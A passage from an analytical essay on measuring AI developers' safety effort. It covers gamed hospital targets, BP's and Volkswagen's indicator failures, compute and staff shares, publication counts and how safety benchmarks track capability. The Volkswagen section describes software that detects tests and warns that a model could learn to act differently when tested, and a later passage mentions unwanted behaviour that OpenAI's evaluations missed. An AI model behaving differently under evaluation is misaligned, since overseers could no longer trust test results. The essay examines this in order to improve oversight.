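The model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That may be reasonable for teachers but is less obviously true of companies. A developer that does no safety work without outside pressure has no monitoring for a reward to displace. Whether a reward helps also depends on how much new effort it attracts and how much existing effort it moves. If the prospect of a better ranking persuaded A to hire four more engineers, it could have nine testers and five monitors, and protection would rise to 45.

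From April 1999, the government wanted women with breast cancer in England to see a specialist within two weeks of referral. *Effect of the UK government's 2-week target on waiting times* compared waits in southeast England before and after that date. The wait to see a specialist became shorter, but the wait for treatment became longer and the total hardly changed. The target seems mostly to have moved the delay, although the comparison has no control group, so something else may have lengthened the wait for treatment. The model predicts this pattern when one part of a process has a target and the next part competes for the same staff.

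### English hospitals

England's health service later provided a much larger test. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each of the local trusts that run hospitals and ambulance services, based on about fifty kinds of target. Managers whose trusts did badly could lose their jobs, and the system became known as "targets and terror".

The reported figures improved quickly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) notes that the share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes since 1996, yet some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Even the worst trust reached nearly 70% after the government made this a key target for the star ratings, which meant that more depended on meeting it.

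Part of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and the records of some showed a spike at eight minutes where one would expect a smooth decline. Some trusts classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening, and others more than 50%. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

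Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from practices like these. The Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. There was no systematic audit, and Bevan and Hood admit that most of the evidence of gaming turned up by chance. They also worry that gaming spreads, because organisations that report honestly learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Gaming could spread this way because, as the calculation above shows, once it is common, readers who see an honest developer's score of 2 will credit it with only 0.5.

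Patient surveys offer a partial check on the official figures. In 2004/05, the official figures showed 96% of patients spending less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients' memories aren't perfect, but the official figure was probably too high. Even so, patients also reported an improvement.

Comparing England with Scotland is a better way to tell real progress from false progress. Scotland took control of its own health policy in 1999 and didn't adopt the English system. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used quarterly data from 1997/98 to 2003/04 on people waiting for planned hospital treatment. They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England, which removes anything that affected both countries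 equally. The targets cut the number of people waiting over six months by about 20% and the number waiting over a year by about 60%. The size of the effect differed between published and unpublished data, but all three data sources showed a fall. Scotland also had targets but did little to enforce them, so the study measures the effect of strict monitoring and sanctions more than the effect of having a target.

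A second study by the same team, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for the side effects that the multitask model predicts. It found that the average wait fell by 13 days, while hospitals treated more planned patients and didn't cut emergency care. It found no evidence that hospitals had treated patients in the wrong order to meet the targets. Hospitals had taken some patients off the waiting lists, temporarily or permanently, but the study's measures of quality showed no sign that this had harmed anyone.

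Other accounts contradict Propper and colleagues about the side effects of the shorter waits. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, published by a British health economics institute, reports a later study by Graham Cookson, who found that waits fell but that this worsened other measures of quality, such as how many patients had to return to hospital. *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research that hospitals hardly treated more patients overall and met the targets by taking people who had waited longest ahead of more urgent cases. Both accounts agree with Propper and colleagues that waits fell. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Strathern's maxim, since waiting time had become a target with severe penalties and still reflected a real change.

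The figures could also get worse. According to the *Independent Investigation of the National Health Service in England*, larger emergency departments and those for specific conditions saw 94% of patients within four hours in 2010, but just over 60% by May 2024. If hospitals could have produced a good figure just by adjusting their records, they would presumably have kept doing so.

AI developers may find it easier to inflate their figures than the hospitals did, because nobody outside the company can check a safety share the way patients could check a waiting time.

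### A refinery and a car maker

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed safety at BP's five American refineries and concluded in January 2007 that BP had relied mainly on personal injury rates to judge process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks). BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. Most workplace injuries are things like falls and cuts, which a refinery can reduce with better boots and handrails while its pressure valves and alarms deteriorate.

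The panel's criticism holds even if the injury rate was accurate. The rate could still leave out the danger that mattered most, and managers who saw it improve had less reason to look for that danger. The panel did not set out to determine the causes of the explosion, so its report is evidence of how BP misread an indicator but doesn't prove that the indicator led to the deaths. A developer could make the same mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives offensive answers and treating a decline as evidence that nobody could steal the model or use it to attack a power grid. Offensive answers are a convenient indicator because they are common enough to count every week, but they have little to do with theft.

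Gasser and colleagues recount how the US Environmental Protection Agency learned in 2015 that Volkswagen had deliberately cheated on emissions tests. The company's engineers had written software that recognised when a diesel car was being tested and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the car would have passed each time. The test was reliable, but its results no longer reflected how the car ran on the road. A developer could build a model to do the same, and Gasser and colleagues warn that a model might also learn to do it without being instructed to.

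A regulator worried about software like Volkswagen's should ask whether the company can tell when a test is happening. For injury rates like BP's, it should instead ask which accidents they leave out, even if the company is honest.

### Four questions to ask about an indicator

Predicting how a measure will be distorted requires knowing what depends on it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the distortion depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure, and the ambulance figures changed most when the government attached star ratings to them. The shape of the reward matters as well as its size. If a regulator demands 30 days of external testing, a developer that used to offer 45 has a reason to cut back to 30. *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service* (Quinn, Bird and Lilford, 2024) looks for this kind of threshold effect by checking for a spike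 in hospitals that just meet a target. A spike suggests that people are responding to the threshold, though it can come from extra work as well as from altered records. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet factories, that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Developers have a similar reason to hold back if the regulator sets each year's requirement from the previous year's results.

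The risk of distortion depends partly on how cheaply a developer can improve the number without improving what it measures. Suppose A spends $500 million a year on computing power. Raising its safety share from 12% to 16% honestly means moving $20 million from other work. Reclassifying some testing as safety work costs perhaps $50,000 in accountants' time. If first place in the newspaper's table is worth $5 million to A in good publicity and easier hiring, only the false improvement is worth its cost. If first place is worth $30 million, both are, but the false one still yields a larger net gain. Raising the reward therefore doesn't solve the problem while the cheap method remains available.

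The risk of distortion depends partly on who records the figure. Ambulance trusts recorded their own response times, and only an inspection revealed that they had changed some of them. A figure is harder to inflate if a second party keeps its own record, as outside testers do of the days they spent with a model. A second record helps less if the party keeping it also benefits from a high figure, such as a testing firm that hopes for another contract.

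It helps to check how much a measure leaves out of what it is meant to represent. The multitask model and the refinery case both suggest that the unmeasured part deserves most attention when it is essential and competes with the measured part for the same people's time. For example, extra testing is more likely to weaken security if the same engineers do both.

The table applies these questions to four indicators. The rewards for the first three are invented. The fourth is Zhu's measure of how openly companies revise their safety frameworks, and probably little depends on it so far.

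| Indicator | What depends on it | Cheapest way to improve it | Who can record it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of computing power | Place in a newspaper's table | Move testing to another heading | The developer | Work that needs little computing power |
| Days of external testing | Faster approval | Hand over an unfinished version early | The developer and the testers | Quality of the testing, and everything after release |
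| Flaws fixed before release | Customers' trust | Leave easy flaws in early versions | The developer | Flaws that nobody found |
| Share of framework changes announced | Probably little so far | Announce every change, including weaker promises | Anyone with both versions and the announcement | Whether the company keeps its promises |

The computing share is the easiest of the four to distort. The share of announced changes is much harder to fake, since anyone can compare the documents. But if a licence depended on it alone, a developer could qualify by announcing that it was abandoning its commitments.

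## Measuring what developers put in: compute, staff, money and publications

The simplest way to measure safety effort is to count the computing power (compute), staff time and money a developer puts into it. Publications are an output, but outsiders often count them too, because they are public and some work must have gone into them. These counts can be good evidence of effort if everyone counts the same things, but they can't show that a model became safer.

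### Share or amount

Suppose developer A uses 50 of its 1,000 units of compute for safety (5%), and developer B uses 30 of its 200 (15%). A uses more compute for safety than B, but a smaller share of its total.

The amount is the better guide to how much safety research a company can do. A can run a safety experiment that needs 40 units, but B can't. The share is probably better evidence of how seriously a company takes safety, because it shows how much of its other work the company gave up.

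The share also depends on what counts as the total. Suppose A uses 700 units to serve its customers, while B has hardly any customers and uses 10. If the total is the compute left for research and development, A spends 50 of 300 units on safety (16.7%) and B spends 30 of 190 (15.8%). A now leads on share as well, although neither company has changed how it uses its compute.

Relabelling is easier still. A uses 100 units to run filters that check what customers type and what the model answers. If A counts this filtering as "safety", it reports 150 units of 1,000, or 15%, and matches B without doing any new research. The label has some basis, since filters do prevent some harm. But B runs filters too, and if they use 20 units, B could report 25% on the same definition. Comparing A's broad figure with B's narrow one is therefore misleading. The broad figure would also mislead anyone following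 A over time, because filtering grows with the number of customers, so A's "safety compute" would rise with its sales.

Compute figures can mislead even when nobody relabels anything. A safety team that learns to run its tests on half the compute will report a lower figure for the same work, and a team that wants a higher figure can run the same test twice. Work that needs little compute also barely shows up in the figure, and rewarding higher figures would draw people away from that work, as the multitask model predicts.

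### A pledge, a proposal and a disclosure

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes it as a promise to use 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by then for superintelligence alignment, over four years. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to act as intended.

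The words "to date" tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge is worth 20. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. It also calculates that OpenAI's own forecast for its data centres could mean growth of about 2.5 times a year up to the end of 2027. At those rates, the 100 units would become 900 after two years and about 5,600 after four, so the pledged 20 would fall to 2.2% of OpenAI's compute and then to less than 0.4%. The real decline may be slower, because "secured" can include chips that a company has ordered but not yet received. But OpenAI could have meant 20 units' worth of use spread over the four years, which would be less than 20 units running the whole time.

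OpenAI disbanded the team behind this work in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. This is a bad sign, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept the pledge, which had about three years left and could have counted other teams' work. To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had in July 2023, which work it counts as superintelligence alignment, and how much compute that work has used since.

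Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike the amount in OpenAI's pledge, this amount would grow with a company's annual budget. It is also measured in money, so it covers salaries as well as chips. "Ethical use" is a broad category, which would make it easier for companies to reach a third by reclassifying other spending.

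The most detailed disclosure so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, the main result on compute was that about 6% of what Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The figure was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

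Other reporters described the same disclosure differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". The disclosure was about research compute and safety work in general, but this wording refers to all compute and one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample to 13–20 July and describes the 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used. Because the reports disagree about what the 12% measures, the 6% is much safer to quote.

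The difference between research compute and all compute is large enough to matter. Gan calculates from the company's October 2026 registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year. If customers used the full 27% and the rest went to research, 6% of research compute would be about 4.4% of all compute. Free users and other internal work also used some of the rest, so the figure would be lower.

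A single week is also a small sample. A company may test heavily in the week before a launch and very little in the week after, so its choice of week can change the result. Gan adds that the 6% relies on "best-effort" labels, and that Anthropic plans and assesses its compute as one pool, not workload by workload. Any company that works this way has to sort its jobs into safety and other research afterwards and decide where to put the unclear ones. Still, Anthropic published a rather unflattering number and a rule for the unclear cases, which is more informative than a pledge. Reuters reports that the company will publish these measures regularly.

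The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal controls and independent auditors. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research in August 2026. IFP, an American think tank, suggests incentives for companies to move compute and talent away from automated AI research once that research passes a risk threshold. Companies could move these resources to safety research or to spreading the use of AI, so a company could comply fully without adding to its safety research.

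### How much safety a share of compute buys

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that initially uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Gan assumes that the company's compute doubles every six months and that it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. A regulator looks for the split that minimises the chance of humans permanently losing control of AI, but it can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and cannot delay any level of capability by more than a year.

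Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge lowers the danger at every later date. If $s$ is safety's share of compute, the speed at which knowledge grows, compared with its speed at the starting share of 5%, is

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

The first half is learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what a company learns from studying the models its customers already use. The second half needs compute and has diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5% to 10% makes knowledge grow about a fifth faster, and raising it from 5% to 14.8% makes knowledge grow 36% faster. If this is even roughly right, a company that reports twice its rival's share is learning much less than twice as fast.

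In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with the starting split of compute. It falls to 57.7% if the regulator raises safety's share to a constant 14.8% and takes the extra compute from customers. It falls further, to 52.1%, with the same loss to customers, if safety gets 25.8% for the first part of the period and 5% after that. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less when compute is taken early because there is less of it and the models are weaker. Someone who compared two companies, one under each policy, in a single week near the end would see the one with the better policy reporting 5% and the other reporting 14.8%, and would rank them the wrong way round.

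The source of the extra compute also matters. Once safety's share has reached 14.8%, a small increase reduces the danger 25% more if the compute comes from capability research than if it comes from serving customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn before each new ability arrives. Slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models, so the best source depends on how much harm the delay does. In the model, the compute should come from capability research if that research already takes more than about 64% of the total. Gan argues that Anthropic's 2026 accounts support taking it from there, since at least 73% of the company's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, though he admits that this includes free users and internal use. A published safety share doesn't show which source a company used.

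These results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes his results as what that example's judgments imply, not as estimates. He also runs the model with a starting chance of 25%. The 5% for safety is also an assumption. It is 5 of the 55 percentage points that go to research of either kind, or about 9% of research compute, roughly 1.5 times Anthropic's 6%.

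The main version of the model also assumes that learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount. Developer A, which uses 50 of its 1,000 units for safety, would then learn more slowly than B, which uses 30 of its 200. This assumption is convenient for following one company as it grows, as Gan does, but it would be a strange basis for comparing companies of different sizes.

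### Research that makes models both safer and more capable

Some safety research also makes models more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful, and so easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues think there is no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more useful.

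Suppose A spends 70 units on this mixed research, in addition to the 50 it spends purely on safety. Its safety share is 5% if it excludes the mixed research, as Anthropic does when the benefits are equal, and 12% if it includes all of it. A company could more than double its figure to look good by switching from the first rule to the second. Counting half of the mixed research gives 8.5%, which is just as arbitrary, though it looks like a fair compromise. It is better to publish both the low and high figures, as Zhu does with the strict and lenient rates of silent revision.

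Gan tests how much this kind of overlap matters to a regulator that has to fix a constant split of compute before it knows how safety research works. Gan tries 13 possibilities, which differ in, among other things, how productive the research is and whether it also advances capability. In the ten cases without overlap, fixing the split early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with knowing which case applies and picking the best split from the same list. With overlap, the largest increase is 5.9 points in the version where customers can use all the compute freed when capability research ends.

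The gap is larger because overlap reduces the losses from moving compute into safety research. If that research also speeds up progress, the move delays the company less and takes less away from customers. A regulator who didn't know about the overlap would ask for too little safety research. Finding out whether there is overlap would eliminate the 5.9 points, whereas finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce them at all. Gan's exercise assumes that the regulator could find out about overlap perfectly and for free, so it doesn't prove that sorting the mixed cases is worth the trouble. But it suggests that a company reporting its safety compute should say how much of it also improves its products.

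### Staff, time and money

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. Four of them record what goes into the research. The paper rates how feasible each measure is to collect and how sensitive it would be, for instance because it reveals a company's strategy to competitors.

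| Measure | What the company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Average share of working time on each activity, from tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute distribution | Compute used for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI and customers | Moderate to high | High |
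| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | High | Moderate |

The measure that is easiest to collect says the least about safety. The capital share is

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}} \times 100$$

and it has no separate entry for safety at all. Chan and colleagues want it because spending should shift from salaries to compute as AI does more of the work. It can also rise because chips become more expensive or because the company wastes compute. For safety, it mainly helps to convert a share of compute into a share of money.

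Suppose developer A has a research budget of $1 billion, with $800 million for compute and $200 million for staff. It spends $48 million of the compute budget and $40 million of the staff budget on safety. Its safety share is then 6% by compute, 20% by staff costs and 8.8% by total spending, and it can truthfully publish any of the three. Bengio and colleagues call for a third of the budget to go to safety, which would be $333 million, almost four times the $88 million A spends.

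The next year, A spends $1.8 billion on compute and the same amount as before on staff. Safety still gets 6% of compute spending and 20% of staff spending. Safety spending rises by 68%, to $148 million, but its share of the budget falls from 8.8% to 7.4%. Growth like this is realistic. Gan reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. If a company growing at that pace doubled its spending on safety compute, safety's share of its compute spending would still fall by half.

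Internal accounting can also easily change a company's spending figures. A can charge its safety team the customer price for compute instead of what the chips cost to run. If the customer price is three times as high, the $48 million becomes $144 million, even though the safety team runs no more experiments.

The compute distribution has no entry for safety either. It separates evaluation from training, for example, but evaluation includes both tests of how well a model writes code and tests of whether it could help someone build a weapon. A company would have to divide each entry again to get a safety figure. Chan and colleagues expect that companies already track compute carefully because it is so expensive, and they see sorting it into categories as the main difficulty. They suggest software that labels each job as it enters the computing cluster, so that the company doesn't have to sort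 everything afterwards. They also warn that the results may not be comparable between companies that organise their research differently. Because the figures are so sensitive, they suggest that companies could report them confidentially.

Headcount is a closer measure of safety effort, because Chan and colleagues want it broken down by team, with trust and safety staff counted separately from, for example, those who train new models. They exclude marketing, legal and other business staff, and people who build products on existing models. Companies already have most of this information in their personnel records, and outsiders can estimate some of it from LinkedIn.

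Headcount doesn't show how much time people spend on safety. A company with 50 people working on safety full time puts in the same hours as one with 100 people working on it half the time, but the first may report 50 safety researchers and the second 100, or none if those 100 officially belong to other teams. A company could also raise its safety headcount immediately by moving staff who review customer complaints into the safety team. Losing one outstanding researcher, meanwhile, would barely change the count. Chan and colleagues would therefore add information on performance, such as salaries or how much compute each researcher may use, but they admit this is hard to measure and awkward to publish.

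Headcount is also becoming less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic disclosed in September that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Reuters. A safety team that shrinks from 60 people to 40 while gaining a thousand agents may be getting more done. It may also have fewer people who can notice the agents' mistakes, a danger Chan and colleagues raise about research in general. A falling headcount alone doesn't show which is happening, so it makes sense to report it with the compute the team's agents use.

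Records of how researchers spend their time would help account for people who work on safety part of the time. Chan and colleagues imagine software that uses AI to recognise what is on a researcher's screen and classify it as an activity, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an AI's work. The company would publish averages across all its researchers. These categories don't capture the purpose of the work, so debugging a safety test and debugging a new product would both count as writing code. The company would have to record the purpose as well.

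The software would also miss work done away from a screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and many employees would object to having their screens monitored. If bonuses or rankings depended on the result, people could leave a safety document open while they did something else. Paper time sheets can be gamed too, but the software's figures would also look more precise than they are.

In most cases the company would collect all four measures itself, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may find them hard to verify. Outsiders can at least compare the measures with one another. If a company doubles its reported safety compute while its safety headcount, its researchers' time and its agents' workload stay the same, it may have found a use for much bigger experiments, or it may have changed what it counts as safety compute. Because the measures are parts of a formative construct,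 disagreement between them doesn't prove manipulation, but an auditor can use it to decide what to ask about first.

### Publications

Anyone can count a company's publications without its help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to a language model, which estimated how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

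Anthropic's share fell clearly, OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to lead by a wide margin because of its reputation as the safety company. He concluded that this reputation mostly dates from around 2023, and he thought someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The data are too thin to support much of this. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes that year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke notes that the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. He also counts every publication as one unit, whether it took two people a week or thirty people a year, and he calls this the analysis's biggest fault. DeepMind's figures aren't really comparable with the other two companies', because adding a paper to an index takes much less effort than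 putting a post on a company's front page.

Readers found more serious problems when Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had missed. If, for example, the main site had 20 posts in a year, 8 of them about safety, and the alignment blog had 10 more, all about safety, counting both would raise Anthropic's safety share from 40% to 60%. Finke agreed that he should add the missing blog. Until someone does, the decline in Anthropic's share could partly reflect a change in where the company publishes its safety work.

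Another reader objected that DeepMind freely publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, such as applications of AI in other fields. This lowers DeepMind's safety share without showing how it divides its work on its most advanced models. The same reader said that companies rarely publish research that makes those models more capable, so no one can answer Finke's question from public data at all. Finke had assumed that companies would publish successful results after about six months.

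Even if every paper is classified correctly, a developer can raise the share of its papers that are about safety by keeping other research secret. Suppose it publishes 20 papers on safety and 20 on capabilities, a safety share of 50%. If it stops publishing its capabilities research so that competitors can't copy it, the share rises to 100% without any more work on safety. The developer could also split one safety project into three short papers, or put the word "safety" in more of its titles, which would be enough to mislead a program that classifies papers by title alone.

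Counting only safety papers avoids the problem of hidden capability research. Delaney and colleagues did this for the same three companies from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read the titles and abstracts of the resulting 80 papers and put each paper in the category that fitted it best. They also corrected an earlier version that had left out some relevant papers because of an error in their code. Mistakes like this are easier to find in public papers than in a company's private accounts.

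Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback, 19 about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), 10 about making models behave reliably in unusual situations, and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. None were about the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. The breakdown by topic is probably the most useful thing about counting papers, because a share of compute or a count of staff couldn't have revealed these gaps. Delaney and colleagues didn't count the companies' other research, so the breakdown can't show whether safety is a large or a small part of what the companies do.

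Safety research can go unpublished too. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons, including that a paper might help competitors or a foreign government, or show attackers how to get around a safeguard. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing it up. Interpretability research is relatively harmless to publish, but some research on defending models against attack is safer to keep private. A company with few papers on defence may therefore be neglecting it, or may be doing a lot of it and withholding the results for good reason.

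Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking what each company stood to gain from each kind of research, whether in reputation, regulatory compliance or more useful products. If a company has published nothing on a topic and has no commercial reason to study it, it is reasonable to suspect that little work is going on. Missing papers are much weaker evidence of this when the research would clearly help the company. This method is informed guesswork and can't produce a number for a ranking, but it is better than assuming that no papers means no research.

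## Measuring results: safety tests and incident counts

Outsiders also judge developers by results, mainly scores on safety tests and counts of incidents in which a model caused or nearly caused harm. These results depend on the developer's safety work, but also on how capable the model is, whether it recognises that it is being tested, and how hard the developer looks for problems.

### How a safety test produces a score

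A safety benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Suppose one contains 500 requests for dangerous help, such as how to break into a neighbour's email. A researcher sends each request to the model, and a grader marks the answer as harmful or not. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that", or another language model. Developer A's model gives 30 harmful answers and scores 94%, and developer B's gives 50 and scores 90%.

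A could have scored higher without doing more to reduce harm. With 500 requests, a gap of four points is unlikely to be luck, though with 100 it easily could be. But A might have trained its model on the benchmark's requests, which anyone can download. Its model might also refuse harmless requests, which this benchmark doesn't check. Or the model might be too weak to give instructions that work, so the grader marks its attempts as harmless.

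Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or only on pass rates like these. A pass rate counts an insult and instructions for poisoning a reservoir as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels they use. In 68% of the benchmarks, the test is a single exchange, although people often talk to a model for hours. Yu and colleagues call these counts indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

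They also found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only risks that had already been identified. OpenAI ran into a different sort of risk in 2026, with a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company as saying that monitored internal use revealed unwanted behaviour its existing evaluations had missed. Even an accurate, perfect score on those evaluations would not have warned of this behaviour. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

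A pass rate also treats rare and common requests alike. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm. Such requests make up about 5 in 10,000 real queries, so the model would answer a self-harm request roughly once in every 100,000 queries. It refused 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The paper's results for these two categories match the formula only if the prevalences printed beside them are swapped. With either pairing, answered requests in the category with the higher result make up about 1% of all queries, some 800 to 1,000 times the figure for self-harm. Yet raising the refusal rate for self-harm by one percentage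 point would improve a developer's average refusal rate as much as a one-point rise in the most common category.

The paper makes ten recommendations, and a developer could follow several of them when it reports a score. It could list the risks the benchmark leaves out, call the result an observed frequency instead of a probability of harm, and record the exact versions of the model and grader. Other recommendations take much more work. Yu and colleagues want benchmark makers to search for new kinds of failure and to ask the people affected whether the scenarios resemble harms they have experienced.

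### Scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The title is the paper's term for passing off a more capable model as progress on safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of rescaled scores, with one row for each model, and $v$ is the list of weights, the capability score of model $i$ is

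$$c_i = (Bv)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. This correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, −100% if they are reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated.

| What a high score is supposed to mean | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
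|---|---|---|
| Recognises what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoids American stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resists tricks that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

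Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely track capability. They treated correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer could probably raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model.

The correlation alone doesn't prove this. Companies that can afford bigger models may also do more safety work, which would raise both scores. But TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability, at 69.7%, among base models, which haven't had the later training in which developers do much of their safety work. So safety work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

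The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. A popular measure of this, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(p - C)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence the model states and $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration term is zero for each, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, only because their accuracy differs. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for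 a measure that uses only the calibration term.

A strongly negative correlation also makes effort hard to measure. Ren and colleagues consider the weapons benchmark hard to misuse, because a developer can't improve its score by making the model more capable. But a company whose model is too weak to answer many biology questions gets a good score without doing any safety work. If that company ranked above one with a stronger model and a large team working on biological risks, the ranking would mostly reflect the weaker model's lack of biology knowledge.

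Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't reliably prevent its misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with a clear right answer to contrast with its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind still presented them as a measure of safety.

These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. In that sample, more capable models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion. But in August 2025 OpenAI reported substantial improvement on this in GPT-5. OpenAI was assessing its own model and used different tests, but the result suggests that a developer who works on the problem can reduce it even as models become more capable. Yu and colleagues' review supports the broader complaint about validity, but it examined how benchmarks are designed and didn't recalculate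 any correlations.

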